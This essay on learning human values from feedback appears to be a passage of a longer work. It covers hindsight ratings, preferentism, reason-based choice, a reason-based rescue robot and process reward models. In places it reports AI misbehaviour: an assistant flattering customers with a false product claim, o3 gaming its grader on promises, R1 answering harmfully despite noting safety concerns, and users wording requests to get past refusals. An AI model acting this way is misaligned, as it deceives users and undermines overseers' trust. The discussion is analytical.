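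| Average result | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the immediate ratings would have slightly preferred the first assistant, even though its customers would, on average, have been better off buying nothing.

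This is good evidence against trusting a customer's first impression, but weaker evidence against foresight in general, because the people giving immediate ratings could not see the specifications. An overseer who could see them would have caught the false 8K claim before anyone bought a television. The researchers also told participants what they needed, so the study can't show whether hindsight helps people who are unsure what they want. People took part only in the test, so it remains unclear whether training the assistant on human ratings would have worked as well.

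Farquhar and colleagues object that hindsight brings back the multi-step tricks MONA is meant to remove. They would rather keep foresight and address flattery by helping overseers judge better. Hindsight simulation offers some protection, because the simulator can work out the consequences without using the assistant's claims. Lying about a television's resolution doesn't change the resolution the simulator reports. But the assistant could still steer customers towards choices that the simulator wrongly predicts will go well, much as the loan AI influenced the model that made the decision. This risk is small when customers are choosing a television, but it is larger in a long project.

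### When each is closer to endorsement

A judgment made in hindsight is probably closer to endorsement when the consequences come soon, the person can recognise them and the AI has little chance to tamper with them. Hindsight is also better when people have to try something to know whether they like it. A patient may welcome a chatbot's cheerful tone on Monday and be tired of it by Friday, and an overseer could hardly have predicted which patients would tire of it.

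Judging a plan beforehand works better than judging it by its results when the possible harms are rare, delayed or hard to undo. Suppose that staying on the drug against the doctor's advice seriously harms one patient in fifty. The other forty-nine may be satisfied with the flattering system's advice, and an AI trained on their ratings would mostly learn to repeat it. Many of them would presumably withdraw their approval if they knew the risk they had run. A doctor who judged the advice beforehand would have rejected it for all fifty.

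A developer could show each patient the whole range of simulated results, including the one serious harm. The patient's judgment would then be better informed, but someone would first have to forecast how common the harm is. Judging a thirty-year policy by simulated hindsight also depends on how accurately the simulator forecasts, so it does not avoid Ought's first problem.

Results can also change the person who judges them. Heath gives the example of recommendation systems that gradually shift people's preferences towards more engaging and less informative content. After a year, a user may be happy with a feed that they would have refused at the start. People sometimes change their tastes for the better, so the earlier judgment isn't always right. But the feed didn't influence that judgment, and a developer who asks only afterwards won't find out that the user would have refused.

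## The case that preferences are built from reasons

When a user comes to enjoy a feed they would once have refused, whether their earlier or later judgment deserves more trust depends on why their taste changed. The later one does if they have learned to appreciate a new kind of humour, but the earlier one does if the feed has worn down their patience for anything longer than a minute. The two judgments alone don't show which of these happened.

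Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this problem is general. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach to alignment, which assumes that preferences adequately represent human values, that rational people satisfy their preferences as fully as possible, and that AI systems should do the same on people's behalf. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still describes this as the dominant technical paradigm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences derive from values and reasons, so a system that learns only preferences will struggle when different reasons apply in a new situation.

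### Thin and thick concepts

Mathematically, a preference is just an ordering of two options. It can stand for a tendency to choose one of them, for liking one more, or for a considered judgment that one is better. Philosophers call such a concept thin because it conveys only that one thing ranks above another. A thick concept both describes and evaluates. When we call a doctor's reply honest, we praise it and also describe something the doctor did. Health, beauty and humour are thick concepts too.

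Suppose the patient likes a reply because it is honest about the danger of stopping the drug. A week later the patient asks about a rash that is harmless. Someone who knew that the patient valued honesty would expect them to want to be told so, while someone who knew only that they had preferred a warning might expect them to want another one.

Developers could treat honesty and helpfulness as features for a reward model to score, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this risks oversimplifying the concepts. A reader has to compare a research paper with what the field already knows to judge whether it is novel. Similarly, an observer judging whether an action was helpful has to work out what the person being helped was trying to do and whether the action furthered it.

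But they also suggest that language models may have absorbed much of the meaning of such words from human text. A reward model built on a language model could use that knowledge, so complexity alone is a weak objection to using features. Combining the features into a single score is a bigger problem.

### Values with no common scale

One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. If no common scale measures both political freedom and material security, the two values are incommensurable. Someone facing this choice may then have a preferential gap, which means they prefer neither option but don't regard the two as equally good.

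A small improvement to one option can distinguish a gap from a tie. If the two options were exactly equal, an extra $100 a year in the new country would settle the matter, but many people would still be torn.

A standard reward model can't represent this. Suppose people split evenly between staying and moving, so both options get a score of 0, and 95% of them prefer the move with an extra $100 to the same move without it, so the improved move gets a score of 3. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts that 95% will choose the improved move over staying, though the real split would probably remain close to even.

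Some decision theorists think gaps are irrational because they leave people open to exploitation. A person might swap the improved move for staying, then staying for the ordinary move, and end up $100 a year worse off without accepting an option they thought worse than the one they held. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a person can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down.

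They model human choice in three stages: evaluate, commensurate, then decide. A person first judges the options separately by each value at stake. The person then trades the values off as far as possible, in a way that depends on context, and may leave some pairs of options unranked. Finally, the person acts on whatever ranking results. The patient might evaluate each option for safety, symptom relief and long-term effects. As long as stopping is dangerous, the trade-off is easy. Once the doctor's schedule removes that danger, the patient has to weigh relief now against health later, which may be much harder. People don't go through all three stages every time, since they often rely on habit instead.

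Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can be appropriate for a system with a limited job, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can easily trade off their values. They object to using such scores for a general assistant that works with someone across many parts of life.

### The standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI should meet the normative standards that fit its role. For a narrow tool, these are the criteria for doing its task well. For a general assistant, they are the standards of a good assistant, which doesn't assume that what someone wanted in one context is what they want in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without pushing them towards one. It also respects their values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and it may refuse requests that would harm others.

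The flattering system fails by these standards even if the patient is delighted with it. A good assistant would explain the doctor's schedule, ask the patient what worries them about stopping, and let them decide.

Developers already do some of this, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out. Raters in RLHF usually judge whether a reply is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than whether they would personally enjoy it. Their verdicts are evidence about a standard, and a rater's own weakness for flattery makes that evidence less accurate. Paying contractors to judge replies meant for strangers makes more sense if they are applying a standard than if they are reporting their own tastes. But the conclusion about roles does not by itself favour feedback on reasons, because a developer could try to teach the standards of good assistance through verdicts alone.

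A standard is also only as good as the role it belongs to. A shop owner might think a good sales assistant is one that sells the most expensive television. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that everyone affected negotiate the standards, but this is difficult when people disagree.

### Opposite values behind the same choices

Perhaps an AI could infer people's values from their choices. The usual obstacle is that several value systems can fit a limited set of choices but imply different choices in new cases. When the patient prefers the advice to stay on the drug, they may value safety or reassurance. The doctor's safe schedule distinguishes the two, because a patient who values safety will now want to follow it.

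Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a deeper ambiguity remains even when an observer can predict every choice a person would ever make. They describe a person by two things. A reward function R represents what the person values. A planner p turns those values into behaviour, and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, and looks for a pair that produces it:

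p(R) = π

Any reward function can fit a person's behaviour if it is paired with the right planner, the process that turns values into actions. A planner can simply be defined to produce that behaviour whatever the values are. The same behaviour could therefore come from someone who is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they choose, someone who wants the opposite and always chooses the worst option by their own standards, or someone who wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. These accounts predict the same future choices but differ on what would help the person. An AI that believed the second account would work against everything the person seemed to want.

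Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes its values and planner. Reversing both adds very little to that length, so complexity is a weak reason to dismiss the perverse account. They also argue that a realistic account of a person is probably longer than the absurd ones because it has to describe each bias exactly, including, for example, why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This second argument is a conjecture with informal support.

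In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the better hand. The two motives are opposites here, but both lead her to call. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that someone who could see whether Alice reasoned from the cards or from Bob's manner might be able to tell which motive she had.

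Suppose the patient goes on taking the drug after the doctor supplies the schedule. The patient may value relief now above health later, or may value health more but lose their nerve each morning. An AI that accepted the first account would help them renew the prescription, while one that accepted the second would help them follow the schedule. If the patient asks for daily reminders about the schedule, that supports the second account only if people's plans for themselves express their values better than their behaviour in the moment does. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a normative assumption, and show that observation alone can't establish it.

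Asking for the patient's reasons does not avoid the problem, because what people say is behaviour too. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people assess their own values differently when the order of survey questions changes. A patient's explanation helps if the listener can assume it mostly reflects what the patient values. That is often a sensible assumption, but so is the assumption that people mostly choose what they value. The proof therefore doesn't show that stated reasons are better evidence than choices.

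### Dietrich and List's theory of reasons

Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, give a mathematical account of how reasons produce preferences. Every option has properties, but only some of them motivate a person at a given moment. Call the set of motivating properties M. The person also has a weighing relation, written ≥ here, which ranks sets of properties against one another. Their preference between options x and y then follows a simple rule:

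The person weakly prefers x to y exactly when {properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}

"Weakly prefers" means that they like x at least as much as y. Dietrich and List (2013), in *Where do preferences come from?*, illustrate the rule with cakes that can be sweet, healthy, both or neither. The person's weighing relation is:

{sweet, healthy} > {healthy} > {sweet} > {neither}

Suppose the shop has only two cakes left, one healthy but not sweet and the other sweet but not healthy.

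| Properties that motivate the person | What counts for the healthy cake | What counts for the sweet cake | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetness | Nothing | Sweet | Sweet cake |
| Health | Healthy | Nothing | Healthy cake |
| Both | Healthy | Sweet | Healthy cake |
| Neither | Nothing | Nothing | Indifferent |

A person thinking only about sweetness picks the sweet cake. If a poster then reminds them about health, they switch to the healthy cake, although their weighing relation has not changed. Weights of 2 for health and 1 for sweetness would produce the same choices, but the theory also allows the importance of one property to depend on which others are present.

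The theory rests on two conditions. First, a person must be indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. Second, when a new property begins to motivate the person, their preference between two options that both lack it must not change. Dietrich and List prove that, under a mild assumption about which sets of properties can motivate someone, a single weighing relation accounts for all of a person's preferences exactly when both conditions hold.

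Dietrich and List discuss an apparent counterexample. Someone who prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant starts to care whether dinner comes with Bordeaux wine, and then prefers the organic restaurant, even though neither restaurant serves wine. They answer that thinking about wine has also made the person care about sophisticated food, which only the organic restaurant offers.

This answer lets a theorist explain away almost any reversal by adding a property afterwards. To make predictions, the theory needs limits set in advance. For instance, if at most three properties can motivate a person at once, that person can sort options into no more than 2³ = 8 levels of preference, which an experimenter could test.

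If the theory is right, developers can mistake shifts in a rater's attention for noise. Suppose a rater chooses a warm reply over an accurate one on Monday, when they are thinking only about warmth, and reverses the choice on Tuesday, when they are also thinking about accuracy. A reward model fitted to both choices would score the replies as equal. But the rater may have ranked accuracy above warmth all along, and would choose the accurate reply whenever they considered both.

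The same mathematics can describe the preferences a person ought to have, if M contains the properties that should count instead of those that do. Dietrich and List imagine a policy maker who supports invading an oil-producing country because he expects cheap oil, which explains his preference but doesn't justify it. A person can also attend to the right properties but weigh them badly. The theory doesn't specify which properties should count or how much, so it can't by itself show which choice the person would endorse.

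### Reasons as desires

David Hume held that reason alone cannot condemn a desire, even a preference for the world's destruction over a scratched finger. A follower of Hume would object that every reason in these examples rests on a desire. The danger of withdrawal gives the patient a reason to stay on the drug only because they want to stay well. In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Wolfgang Schwarz similarly distinguishes between people's reasons for doing something and what they care about for its own sake. Rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella, but people don't usually care about rain for its own sake. They want to stay warm and dry, and an umbrella helps them do that when it rains.

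The Humean may well be right about where reasons end, but the patient's preference for one reply over another is still not basic. It comes from a desire to stay well and a belief that stopping the drug is dangerous, so it changes when the schedule changes that belief. The schedule won't change the preference of a patient who simply craves the drug. An AI that can't tell these patients apart will serve one of them badly.

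A Humean can also accept much of the rest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count desires among reasons, and Dietrich and List allow the weighing relation to be just a set of dispositions to prefer some things to others. A Humean can ask what someone would still want after informed reflection. But if the patient reflects carefully and still cares only about comfort today, the Humean has no further standard for calling that a mistake. On this view, the standards of a good assistant have authority only because people want assistants to meet them.

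### Reasons as features

An economist might reply that a reason is just one more feature to include in a utility function. Schwarz calls Dietrich and List's theory "a rebranded version of multi-attribute utility theory" with some added flexibility. Multi-attribute utility theory, a standard tool for analysing decisions, already ranks options by combinations of their properties. If the description of each choice includes which properties the person has in mind, one fixed utility function can account for the switch between cakes.

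Dietrich and List largely accept this. They show that their theory can be restated as a fixed preference over options as the person perceives them. But they reject the idea that every such switch comes from learning new facts. People rarely unlearn facts, yet someone can go back and forth between cakes as their attention shifts. Someone fighting an alcohol addiction may also stay out of a bar because they expect the wine inside to tempt them, even though they would learn nothing new about wine by going in.

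So the economist is mostly right about the mathematics, but still has to find the right features. Schwarz imagines someone who chooses coffee over peppermint tea for its taste. The coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one, so a utility function that scored only cup colour would predict the choice as well as one that scored taste.

A richer function also doesn't determine which of a person's conflicting choices an AI should serve. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that preference models equate addiction with authentic preference, and that separating them requires a distinction from outside the model. It proposes representing values in a more structured form, which it calls thick models of value, but concedes that these are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

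Extra features can also make it harder to fit one score to the choices of many people. Dong and colleagues give an example with three replies, in which raters prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each time by two to one. A two-to-one preference requires a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. The three gaps would therefore add up to 2.08, but the differences from the first score to the second, to the third and back to the first must add up to zero. A reward model with too few features may treat the first and third replies as tied because it can't distinguish them. Better features correct that mistake but reveal the cycle, which no set of scores can fit exactly. In tests on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, an intermediate amount of detail often fitted best. This problem comes from pooling raters, though, and one person's preferences may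 contain no such cycle.

### More varied choices

A practitioner would say that developers should simply collect more varied data. In the robot-arm example from Hwang and colleagues, where size and colour always went together, one comparison between a small red box and a large blue one would show which the person cared about. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2016 result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh that supports this. If someone always chooses optimally, watching them in a wide enough range of environments reveals their values, apart from the arbitrary scale used to score them.

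People don't always choose optimally, but nobody who builds these systems seriously believes that people always choose what they value least. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people choose about as well as their limited time and thinking power allow, which means giving more weight to decisions made after longer thought. This is a reasonable normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few such assumptions and enough data will be enough to infer what people value.

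This is a good answer for many everyday tasks, but it works less well when people keep making the same mistake. If the patient loses their nerve every morning, a thousand mornings of data will make a learner that doesn't account for this more confident that the patient wants the drug.

Varied examples are also hard to produce. Ten yes-or-no properties can combine in 1,024 ways, and somebody has to think of the combinations that matter. A true statement such as "because it picks up the large box" could rule out many explanations at once, though only experiments can show how often written reasons help.

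More data won't close a preferential gap either. If people are torn between freedom and security, a larger survey only measures more precisely how often they pick each one. An assistant that treated a 51% majority as the answer would push people towards a choice that many of them had not made.

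## The case that an AI must itself respond to reasons

An AI could know exactly what a patient values and use that knowledge only to earn a good rating. Its advice would be good as long as good advice and good ratings went together. Some philosophers and engineers want the AI's own choices to depend on the reasons that make advice good, such as the danger of stopping a drug suddenly.

### Kant's shopkeeper

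In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. He does this because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant says the shopkeeper's action conforms to duty but isn't done from duty, and so has no moral worth.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, give a modern counterpart. Someone donates the price of a plane ticket to Doctors Without Borders. If they donate because people are dying, they have responded fittingly to the situation. If they donate because it makes them look good, they haven't, although the charity receives the same amount.

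With an AI, moral worth probably matters less than what happens when circumstances change. Suppose the shopkeeper moves from the village to a railway station, where his customers are strangers who will never come back. He no longer gains anything by charging fair prices, so he may well raise them. A shopkeeper who thought cheating was wrong would have no reason to raise his, yet nobody could have told the two apart by watching them in the village.

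### Recognising reasons and reacting to them

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people are morally responsible for an action when the process that produced it, which they call the "mechanism", is the person's own and responds to reasons. To test whether it responds to reasons, we keep the process fixed, imagine that the person had a sufficient reason to act differently, and ask what they would do.

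The test concerns the process behind a decision because outside constraints can hide that process. Suppose a device in a voter's brain would force them to vote for a certain candidate if they began to waver, but they choose that candidate on their own and the device never switches on. They could not have voted otherwise, but they still seem responsible because their own thinking produced the vote. Similarly, a filter that blocked dangerous medical advice would make the cautious and flattering systems look more alike without changing how either reaches its advice.

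Fischer and Ravizza divide responsiveness into receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to act on them. A smoker who knows they should quit but can't is receptive without being very reactive. The theory has three grades of responsiveness:

| Grade | What the process must do |
|---|---|
| Strong | Whenever there is sufficient reason to act differently, recognise it and act on it |
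| Moderate | Recognise reasons in a regular, understandable pattern that includes moral reasons, and act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation |
| Weak | Recognise and act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation |

Making strong responsiveness a condition of responsibility would excuse everyone who ever acted from weakness of will. Weak responsiveness is too easy to satisfy, because someone who responded erratically to a few bizarre reasons could have it. Fischer and Ravizza settled on moderate responsiveness, which requires that someone who treats a ticket price of $1,000 as a reason to stay at home also treat $2,000 as one.

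*Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) takes up Alfred Mele's objection that the moderate grade still requires too little reactivity. Mele imagined a man with agoraphobia who would leave his house if it were on fire, but not for his daughter's wedding. He reacts to one reason, yet it seems harsh to hold him responsible for missing the wedding.

Mele's objection matters even more for AI. Fischer and Ravizza wanted to know whom we may blame, but a patient needs safe advice. A chatbot could still be moderately responsive to reasons if it recognised a danger and ignored it in every case but one. For medical advice, developers should want something much closer to strong responsiveness.

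The test is also difficult to apply to AI because, as Fleig-Goldstein (2026) points out in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, it isn't clear how to identify the mechanism behind an AI's action. Even if a tester keeps the trained model the same and changes only the facts in the prompt, the model may process the new prompt quite differently.

### Default rules for a delivery robot

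In a sense, the flattering system also responds to reasons, since its advice changes with the patient's wishes. So developers have to make the system respond to the right reasons. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this for AI systems trained by reinforcement learning.

Baum and colleagues simulate a robot that carries a parcel across a narrow bridge. People wander around the map and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot steps onto a bridge square where someone is standing, it pushes them in. The researchers add a filter that removes impermissible moves before the robot chooses one.

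The filter uses a logic from John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2012). A default rule links a fact to an action and holds unless something overrides it. The robot has two:

Rule 1: if someone is on the bridge, wait.

Rule 2: if someone is drowning, rescue them.

Rule 2 has priority. When only one of the facts is true, the robot follows the matching rule. When it can wait and rescue at the same time, it does both. The hard case is when the robot can reach a drowning person only by crossing the occupied bridge.

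Horty takes each set of rules the robot might follow and works out which rules would then be binding. A rule is binding if its fact is true, following the set doesn't rule out its action, and no higher-priority rule whose fact is true rules out its action. The set is acceptable, or "proper", if the binding rules are exactly the rules in the set.

| Rules the robot might follow | Rules that are then binding | Proper? |
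|---|---|---|
| Neither | Rule 2, because it outranks Rule 1 | No |
| Rule 1 only | None, because Rule 2 defeats Rule 1 and waiting rules out a rescue | No |
| Rule 2 only | Rule 2 | Yes |
| Both | None, because the robot can't do both | No |

The robot must therefore attempt the rescue, and the filter leaves only moves that begin one.

A new robot wouldn't know which rule has priority, so following either Rule 1 or Rule 2 alone would be proper, and the robot would pick between them at random. Suppose it waits, and a person whom Baum and colleagues call the moral judge tells it that it should have attempted a rescue because someone was drowning. If the robot has no rule to attempt a rescue when someone is drowning, it adds one. It then ranks that rule above the rules it has just followed.

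If the judge had said only "you should have attempted a rescue", without giving a reason, the robot could have linked the rescue either to someone being in the water or to someone being on the bridge. It might then have learned to start a rescue whenever the bridge was occupied, even with nobody in the water.

In this design, the robot's filter acts on the normative reasons the judge names, so a printout of the rules accurately shows why the filter removed a move. But if one judge ranks Rule 2 above Rule 1 and another later does the opposite, the robot records both rankings and its priorities contradict each other. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future research.

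### What happened when the robot was built

Baum and colleagues reported no experiments. Dargasz built the robot and tested it on a small grid in a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025). Separate neural networks handled deliveries, rescues and the risk of pushing someone. The judge was a program with fixed rules, so the experiments don't show how well people would do as judges.

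Dargasz compared this robot with one trained on a single score that combined rewards for deliveries and rescues with penalties for pushing people. Each robot completed 1,000 test runs.

| Result | Reason-based robot | Reward-trained robot |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

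The reason-based robot learned the two rules and which one took priority, and it pushed people only when its duties conflicted. The reward-trained robot avoided pushing anyone because it had learned the details of this map. People took long enough to drown that it could let the other person clear the bridge before going to the rescue. It had also learned where people fell in, and it waited there beforehand.

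Dargasz regards this as overfitting: the robot learned quirks of its training environment that wouldn't hold elsewhere. This explanation is convincing for the habit of waiting at the accident spot, but less so for letting someone off the bridge. A human rescuer would also look at how well the swimmer was coping before knocking anyone into the water. The reason-based robot couldn't do this because its rules didn't refer to time or probability.

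In another test, Dargasz put the reason-based robot in the hard case 1,000 times, with drowning and pushing both left to chance. With a 10% risk of drowning at each step, it completed 761 rescues and pushed someone off the bridge 456 times. When the risk rose to 30%, it kept the same priorities but completed only 413 rescues and pushed someone 450 times.

Dargasz sees some merit in this stability. A rise in risk from 10% to 11% shouldn't reverse a moral priority, but a robot that maximises a score might change its behaviour at a threshold nobody deliberately chose. But a thoughtful judge might want a different priority once most rescues were failing, and Dargasz accepts that the robot should in principle be able to consider consequences.

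The robot could also have the right reason but lack the skill to act on it. When Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, the reason-based robot made 99 rescues in 396 runs with someone in the water, because it kept heading for the old place. The reward-trained robot did worse, with 61 rescues in 791 such runs. Dargasz could repair the reason-based robot by retraining only its rescue network, but had to retrain the reward-trained robot completely.

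The rescue network had learned from outcomes, earning its reward when nobody was left in the water. The judge wanted the robot to help whoever had fallen in first, but the robot went to the nearest person, which its reward allowed. Even a reason-based system may therefore need outcome feedback to learn how to do what its reasons require, and that feedback can teach it something slightly different from what the judge meant.

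### Beyond two facts and two rules

The robot handled a somewhat larger grid with three bridges and four people, making 568 rescues across 577 runs with someone in the water. On the same grid, the method for setting the rival robot's rewards did not finish within the two-hour limit. But the reason-based robot still had only two rules, and it received the true facts from the simulation. Baum and colleagues also assume that the robot can already identify which moves begin a rescue in every situation. Their algorithm checks every possible set of rules, which means four sets for two rules and over a million for twenty, although a more efficient procedure might skip most of them.

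*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to other AI systems, using a language-model therapist as its example. One module determines which kinds of action are permissible, a second selects an action from among them, and a third blocks violations. Jahn and colleagues think nobody could write an exhaustive set of rules for therapy in advance. Instead, a moral adviser, such as a committee of experts, would correct the system case by case and give reasons.

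This makes it easier to collect rules, but the system still has to recognise when they apply. A patient who says "I won't need next week's appointment" may be feeling better or planning suicide. The system must also judge whether a reply counts as assessing the risk of self-harm. A language model could make both judgments, but then only the weighing of reasons would be explicit, and the system's receptivity to reasons would depend on a trained network that is hard to inspect.

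Fixed priorities are another problem. Knoks and Slavkovik criticise a related method that ranks values in the same order in every situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but most philosophers think that a promise can matter more than a child's welfare in other situations. The same objection applies to the robot. If a lifeguard is already swimming towards the drowning person, the robot shouldn't push anyone off the bridge to get there. A judge could add "and nobody else is helping" to Rule 2, but the rule would need many such conditions.

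Replacing the rules with a reward number also has a drawback, because a single number hides the separate considerations behind it. For example, a cigarette is pleasant but unhealthy, while a run is uncomfortable but healthy. Knoks and Slavkovik favour systems that can explain an overall verdict by the reasons that contributed to it. They list Faroldi's *Reasons-based artificial agents* (2026) among the few approaches in machine ethics that use the notion of a normative reason.

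### When trained norms conflict

Most chatbots have no such rules. Developers use preferences to train them to be helpful, honest and harmless. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (Millière, 2025) argues that this training produces only shallow dispositions, which fail when these norms conflict.

Millière starts from W. D. Ross's distinction between prima facie duties, which can be outweighed, and what a person ought to do all things considered. A promise creates a prima facie duty, but the duty to prevent a serious accident can outweigh it. People often act on habit or emotion, but they can also stop and consider which duty matters more in a given case.

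Millière argues that a model trained on preferences has no comparable way to settle a conflict. It follows whichever disposition the prompt's wording activates most strongly, and manipulative users exploit this by wording harmful requests so that refusing seems unhelpful. Developers can train the model to resist each trick they discover, but that training carries over only to similar prompts. Millière cites research showing that preference training mostly changes the first few words of a model's response to sensitive prompts, and that a few harmful training examples can undo it.

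Models that reason before answering still had the problem in Millière's tests. DeepSeek's R1, released in early 2025, sometimes mentioned a safety concern in its chain of thought but gave a harmful answer anyway. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, this looks like receptivity without reactivity. It may not even be receptivity, because a model can learn to write "I should check whether this is safe" as a stock phrase.

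Millière concludes that a model needs to detect when norms conflict in unfamiliar situations, judge how much each norm matters there, resolve the conflict in a principled way and act on the result. OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" trains models to reason about written safety policies before they answer. Millière calls this approach promising but insufficient.

Millière's evidence comes from models that are now well over a year old, and newer ones would have to be tested to see how well they act on their stated reasons. The failures also don't show that preference training could never produce good judgment. Developers could collect comparisons in which a patient's wishes conflict with the patient's safety, varying how severe the danger is and how well the patient understands it. A model trained on enough of these might learn to weigh wishes against safety. Millière would presumably expect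 it to fail on the next unfamiliar conflict, and developers would have to test it on one to find out.

### Must the reasons be explicit?

People can respond to reasons they couldn't state. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who is escaping from slavery. When the chance comes, Huck can't do it, and he lies to protect Jim. Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck deserves credit because he is responding to Jim's humanity, even though he thinks he is doing wrong.

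A trained disposition could pass Fischer and Ravizza's test in the same way. If a chatbot's advice changes whenever the medical facts change in a way that matters, and stays the same when only the wording or the patient's mood changes, the chatbot is responding to the right reasons, whether or not it contains a rule about withdrawal. A "shallow" disposition is then a narrow one. Millière is right to object to dispositions that depend on wording, but this objection doesn't apply to dispositions in general.

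Fleig-Goldstein thinks no simple disposition is enough to make an AI accountable. Someone may be disposed to become addicted to social media without being committed to it. A person who is committed to a norm accepts criticism when they break it and tries to do better. Fleig-Goldstein proposes looking for commitment in behaviour, because researchers can't yet reliably identify beliefs or desires inside AI systems. A committed system would change its strategy when its own limits changed, to keep serving its aim as well as it could.

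Suppose a medical chatbot suddenly has too little computing time to give its usual careful explanation. A system committed to safety might tell the patient to call the doctor before changing the dose, while one that had only learned a routine might give the first half of the explanation and stop. But a system committed to pleasing the patient could adapt just as well, so a test for commitment to safety would have to include cases where the safest advice is not what the patient wants to hear.

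Explicit reasons have the practical advantage that people can challenge them in advance. A doctor who reads the robot's rules can object to Rule 2's priority before anyone falls into the water. To find the same flaw in a trained disposition, someone would have to think of the right test. But this advantage depends on the written reasons controlling what the system does. The robot's rules control its filter, whereas a chain of thought may have little effect on the answer.

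### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

A defender of outcome feedback could argue that nobody needs to examine an AI's motives. Inspections and reputations keep many shops honest without anyone examining the owners' motives, and a customer who always pays a fair price might not care why. If an AI's "motive" means the feature of the situation that determines its answer, the defender is right in the limiting case, because a system whose advice was good in every possible situation, however the facts and incentives varied, would have the right motive. The disagreement is about how a system would behave in situations that nobody has tested.

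Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a deliberately odd 2016 example by David Abel and colleagues, called "Cake or Death". An AI doesn't know whether it is right to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. Baking earns 1 point if baking is right, and killing earns 3 if killing is right. If each act is equally likely to be right and the wrong one earns nothing, baking at once is worth 0.5 points on average, killing at once 1.5, and first asking a companion which is right 2.

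Knoks and Slavkovik call the morality of the AI's behaviour incidental, because it asks only to maximise its expected reward. Asking looks conscientious, but if the companion were away, the same calculation would lead the AI to kill three people.

The late version of OpenAI's o3 kept or broke its promise depending on what it had learned about its grader. Like the shopkeeper, it was mostly honest when honesty was to its advantage.

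A good motive isn't enough either, as the robot that headed for the wrong part of the river showed. A drowning person would rather be rescued out of vanity than have a sincere rescuer get lost on the way. For a narrow tool in stable conditions, developers may only need to test its behaviour thoroughly. Motives matter more when an AI works in many unfamiliar situations, or can tell when nobody is checking.

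Wanting an AI to have the right motives doesn't settle how to train it. Training it on verdicts about enough varied cases might work, and giving the reason for each verdict, as the robot's judge does, could reduce the number of cases needed. Developers would still have to check that a language model had learned to act on the reasons as well as repeat them.

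## Does feedback on each step teach better reasoning than feedback on answers?

Mathematics is the easiest subject in which to test whether feedback on reasoning steps teaches more than feedback on answers, because a computer can usually check the answer and a trained person can usually find the step that went wrong. Researchers have compared the two since 2022, and developers have changed their minds about which to use. Feedback on steps looked like the better choice in 2023, but in early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released one of the best-known reasoning models without using it.

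Some of the disagreement comes from the phrase "better reasoning", which can mean either more correct answers or fewer faulty steps behind correct answers. A training method can improve one without changing the other.

### How reward models grade a solution

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a model's solution that reaches the right answer despite a false statement. The problem asks how many masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model multiplied 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied 6 by 2 to get 12.

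In the training data for an outcome reward model, this solution is labeled "correct" because 12 matches the reference answer. For a process reward model, a person looks for the first mistake and marks that step incorrect and the steps before it correct. Once trained, the outcome model estimates the probability that the answer is right, and the process model estimates the probability that each step is right.

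Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiply the step probabilities to get one score for the solution. Suppose a process reward model gives the mask solution these probabilities:

| Step | Probability that the step is correct |
|---|---|
| Three outings with two changes each make 6 masks | 0.99 |
| So Tyrion uses 6 masks every day | 0.95 |
| There are 2 days in a day, so 6 × 2 = 12 | 0.30 |

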